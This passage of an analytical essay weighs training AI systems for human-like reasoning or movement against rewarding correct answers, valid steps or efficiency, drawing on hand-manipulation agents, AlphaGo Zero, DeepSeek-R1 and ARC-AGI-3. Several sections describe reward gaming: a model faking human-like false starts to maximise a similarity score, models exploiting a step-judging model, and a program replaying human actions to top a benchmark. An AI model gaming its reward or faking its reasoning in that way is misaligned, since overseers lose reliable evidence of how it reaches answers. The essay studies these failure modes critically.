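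In a separate test, judges watched two videos, both of which could show agents, and chose the one that looked more human. In the first study, people won 74% of their pairings and RLPD with MAQ won 71%, so the two looked nearly equal. In the second study, people won 71%, but the same type of MAQ agent won 48% and the best HiMAQ agent won 54%. The choice of opponents probably explains most of the drop. The MAQ agent's opponents in the first study included ordinary agents that rarely looked human, while in the second it faced only people and other MAQ and HiMAQ agents.

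The judges also didn't see typical attempts. Luqman and colleagues closely followed the earlier study's procedure, ranking each agent's 25 attempts by success and human-likeness and picking a video from the top five. Because human-likeness had already influenced which videos the judges saw, their opinions are a less independent check on the similarity scores. The differences between agents were also small. If the ten agents appeared equally often, the gap between 43% for HiMAQ and 37% for MAQ is about three answers out of 53. Luqman and colleagues acknowledge that their study needed more judges and formal significance tests.

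One judge mistook a real person's recording for a machine's because the hand overshot its target and corrected itself twice. Luqman and colleagues attribute these movements to the remote control that people used to make the recordings. As with the ARC logs, an agent trained on these recordings may learn habits that come from the equipment rather than from how people normally act.

### Improving by departing from people

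AlphaGo Zero is the best-known case of a machine improving by departing from human play. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described how it learned only by playing against itself. For comparison, they trained a network of the same design to predict experts' moves. That network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero could beat it within 24 hours of starting to learn. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered some standard human sequences of moves, then shifted to variations that professionals didn't use. Rewarding it for matching experts would have discouraged those variations.

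Go is unusually suited to learning without people because its rules are exact, every game has a winner, and a computer can play millions of games in a few days. When attempts are slow or success is hard to judge, human examples may be the best guide. Even in Go, DeepMind's original AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, started by learning from human games.

DeepSeek made a similar argument about written reasoning in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). Its researchers suspected that human-defined reasoning patterns might limit what a model explored, so they skipped the usual first stage of training on worked examples. They rewarded an early version, R1-Zero, for correct answers and following a simple format. R1-Zero's accuracy on a difficult mathematics competition for school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

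R1-Zero is good evidence that a model can learn to reason well without a reward for human-like steps. Its rise in accuracy doesn't show that human examples would have held it back. Showing that would require a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained on those examples. R1-Zero also started from a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so it had learned from human reasoning, whereas AlphaGo Zero was trained without any human games.

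### Whether similar machines are easier to predict

People might find it easier to work alongside a machine that acts as they do. Guo and colleagues suggest that human-like movement could make robots safer and easier to trust. This is plausible because someone who sees a hand close around a door handle will expect it to turn the handle. RLPD without MAQ opened the door 96% of the time, but by pressing the handle with the back of its hand, and one judge complained that it "opened the door rudely".

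However, the judges only said which video looked more human, which doesn't show that they could predict the agent. Neither study ran a better test, such as stopping each video halfway and asking what the hand will do next, or counting how often people get in an agent's way when they work with it.

Similarity can even make a machine harder to predict. People solve the same problem in many ways, so a machine that matches their full range will vary as much as they do. A lift doesn't behave like a person, but it is much easier to predict. Human-like behaviour may also mislead people about when a machine will fail. For example, someone who watched IQL with MAQ swing the hammer convincingly would expect it to drive in the nail.

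### Whether similar steps are easier to check

Human-like steps have a clearer advantage when people need to check a machine's working. Reasoning is easier to read if it uses familiar language and moves in steps of a familiar size. R1-Zero's working was often hard to follow and sometimes mixed languages. DeepSeek trained the final version of R1 on thousands of examples of more conversational reasoning and rewarded it for keeping to one language. The language reward made the working easier to read but slightly reduced accuracy. A developer could reasonably accept that loss if people were going to rely on the working.

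But a step can be easy to check even if a person wouldn't take it. In the Game of 24, (6 + 2) × (4 − 1) is as easy to verify as the person's solution, though the two share no intermediate states. Computers can also check formal proofs that few mathematicians would want to read. People often skip steps or rely on hunches, so an accurate copy of someone's thinking could be harder to check than a tidy calculation. Readable steps are useful for oversight only if the answer depends on them, and establishing that requires the faithfulness tests described earlier.

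### Why similar reasoning doesn't mean shared goals

The expectation that machines will share human values is the weakest argument for training them to reason like people, because the same method of reasoning can serve different goals. A burglar and a locksmith, for example, can reason identically about how to open a lock. Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver would have reduced the differences between its current state and its goal in the same way, whatever goal they gave it.

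The ARC logs and the recordings of hand movements contain little information about what people value, because researchers chose the task and participants tried to complete it. Even when people choose their own goals, we can't fully infer those goals from their actions, because, as Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000, any observed behaviour is consistent with many possible goals, including complete indifference to the outcome. A person who holds a door open might be polite, want a tip, or be waiting for someone else.

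A defender could reply that some human reasoning is about values. People ask themselves whether a plan would hurt anyone or break a promise, and a machine trained on such reasoning might learn to consider the same questions. This is a reasonable hope, but a machine could write down the questions without their affecting what it does. Human reasoning also includes making excuses, planning crimes and talking oneself into things. A developer would have to decide whose reasoning to copy, and couldn't use a similarity score to make that choice. Guo and colleagues themselves warn that people could use human-like agents for deception or for cheating in competitive games.

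### When the score becomes the reward

Even a good measure of similarity can become unreliable when a developer trains a machine to maximise it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, usually stated as the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Training favours whatever raises the score most easily, and copying the surface form of human steps may be easier than learning the process behind them.

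Suppose 60% of people playing the Game of 24 make the false start in the earlier example (S D E S A B G), while the other 40% go straight to the solution (S A B G). The two routes have a normalized edit distance of 0.43. Now suppose a developer rewards a machine for a low average distance from people.

| What the machine does | Average distance from people |
| --- | --- |
| Never makes the false start | 0.26 |
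| Makes it 60% of the time, as people do | 0.21 |
| Always makes it | 0.17 |

The machine gets the best score by always making the mistake, although two-fifths of people never do. It could also solve the puzzle by checking every combination, then fake the mistake by adding D, E and a return to S to the record before writing the solution. Edit distance can't distinguish this from the person's search. If faking an attempt is easier to learn than a person's way of deciding what to try, training will tend to produce fake attempts.

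A reward based on log-likelihood would discourage the machine from exaggerating the most common route, but the machine could still fake its false starts, as long as it faked them 60% of the time.

Training on the similarity score also makes it weaker evidence of a human-like process, because it moves the likelihood ratio towards 1, meaning that a high score becomes closer to equally likely whether or not the model's process is human-like. More generally, rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks can make that reasoning less informative about how the model reaches its answers.

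### Rewarding answers or valid steps

A developer can reward correct answers instead of similarity to human reasoning, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. This lets a model find a better method than people use, but it also gives full credit for a right answer reached for the wrong reason, as when o3 produced correct ARC grids using a rule that the puzzle's designers hadn't intended.

Rewarding valid steps is a way to address this without requiring the steps to be human-like. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people judge whether about 800,000 steps in a language model's solutions were sound, regardless of whether they would have taken those steps themselves. They used the judgements to train a second model to evaluate steps. When this model chose among many attempted solutions to each problem, it picked a correct one for 78% of the problems, compared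 with 72% for a model trained only on whether final answers were right.

DeepSeek's researchers tried rewarding individual steps and reported that it was hard to define a step in general reasoning or decide whether the step was correct. They also found that when another model judges the steps, the model in training learns to exploit the judge's weaknesses. A reward for valid steps is therefore most reliable when a program can check them exactly, as in arithmetic or formal proofs.

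### Rewarding efficiency

A third alternative, used in ARC-AGI-3, is to compare the number of actions a machine takes with the number people take. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) explains that players use actions to explore a game and learn its rules, and then to carry out a plan. A player who learns quickly needs fewer actions. The winner of a preview competition completed 18 levels, more than any other entry, but took about 256,000 actions and scored only 12.58%. A score based only on levels completed would have given that agent full credit for what was mostly trial and error.

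The basic score for a completed level is

(*h* / *a*)²

where *h* is the human baseline and *a* is the number of actions the machine took. If the baseline is 10 actions, a machine that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and a machine that finishes only four of a game's five levels can't score above 66.7% for that game. A level's score can't exceed 115%, so one lucky shortcut won't dominate the result. (*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) also gives a formula that squares the cap, which would allow 132%, but its text and ARC Prize's documentation both give the lower figure.)

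The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among first-time players who completed it, or the higher of the two middle numbers if an even number of people did. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player but changed this after finding that an unlucky early choice could make that standard impossible to match. The baseline leaves out people who got stuck, so it represents typical successful players. Some levels have very few successful players. For instance, only two of 12 players finished one public game, so the baseline for its last level depends on those two.

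The following table applies the targets to the Game of 24. It counts calculations as actions and uses the original person, who made five calculations, as the baseline. The third solver goes straight to (6 + 2) × (4 − 1).

| Target | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Solver using (6 + 2) × (4 − 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Share of calculations that are valid | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
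| Efficiency relative to the person | 1.15 | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| Similarity to the person (1 − edit distance) | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.29 |

The efficiency score uses people as a standard but doesn't reward solving a problem the way they do. The third solver gets the highest possible efficiency score and the lowest similarity score. Machine 2 would also keep its efficiency score of 1.00 if it replaced the person's false start with a completely different one of the same length.

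GPT-6 Astra's results show the same thing on a larger scale. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. Research & Development World reports that with its reasoning preserved, the model beat the median human baseline on 96% of the levels it completed, taking an average of 51.7% fewer moves per level. A machine that takes 51.7% fewer moves than a person can't closely match that person's sequence of moves, because every missing move is an edit and the normalized edit distance between them must therefore be at least 0.517.

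ARC Prize also observed that Astra represented the games as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. Some people may do something similar in their heads, but the score doesn't depend on whether they do. It also doesn't count reasoning that has no effect on the game, so a machine can reason for any length of time before each move.

Efficiency scores can mislead too. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that only Astra's 62.7% is comparable with the 7.8% scored by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because both used the standard software. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human actions. It meets both targets because it is efficient and matches a person's route exactly, but it doesn't work anything out. The official leaderboard therefore leaves out the public games and uses ones that developers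 haven't seen.

Software designed around particular games can have a similar effect. Claude Opus 4.6 alone scored 0% on a version of one game, but it scored 97.1% with software whose designers had studied some of the public games. On another game, it scored 0% with or without that software. Efficiency is evidence of quick learning only when the problem is new to both the machine and the people who prepared it.

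### Using similarity without rewarding it

Defenders of process similarity can accept these objections and still use it as a check. A developer could train a machine for correct answers and valid steps, then occasionally compare its steps with people's. A sudden drop in similarity could mean that the machine had found a shortcut or a better method, as AlphaGo Zero did, and either would be worth investigating. Because the developer would not reward similarity during training, the machine would have no incentive to fake it.

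The check only works if it uses a different kind of evidence from the training, not just different people. Guo and colleagues held back some human recordings, but both their training and their similarity scores were based on matching recorded movements. Testing whether an agent reacts as people do when the ball slips would be more informative, provided that nobody had trained it on recordings of slips. A developer also has to avoid choosing whichever version of the machine does best on the check, because doing so repeatedly amounts to slowly training the machine on the check.

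Another defence is to train on human examples first and on results later, which is roughly how DeepMind trained the original AlphaGo. This is most attractive when a machine would otherwise be unlikely to stumble on success, as with IQL's 14% success rate on the hand tasks. MAQ instead restricts the agent to human-like movements throughout. This removes the incentive to fake similarity but can also rule out the movements that work best, which may be why RLPD became less successful.

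The case for training on similarity is strongest when a machine's purpose is to represent people. A chess program like Maia can give learners a realistic opponent only if it makes the mistakes that people at their level make. A simulated student is useful for training teachers only if it gets confused the way real students do. Even here, matching recorded steps may not be enough. A simulated student that has learned to write down common mistakes without having the misunderstandings that cause them could mislead a teacher about which explanations help.
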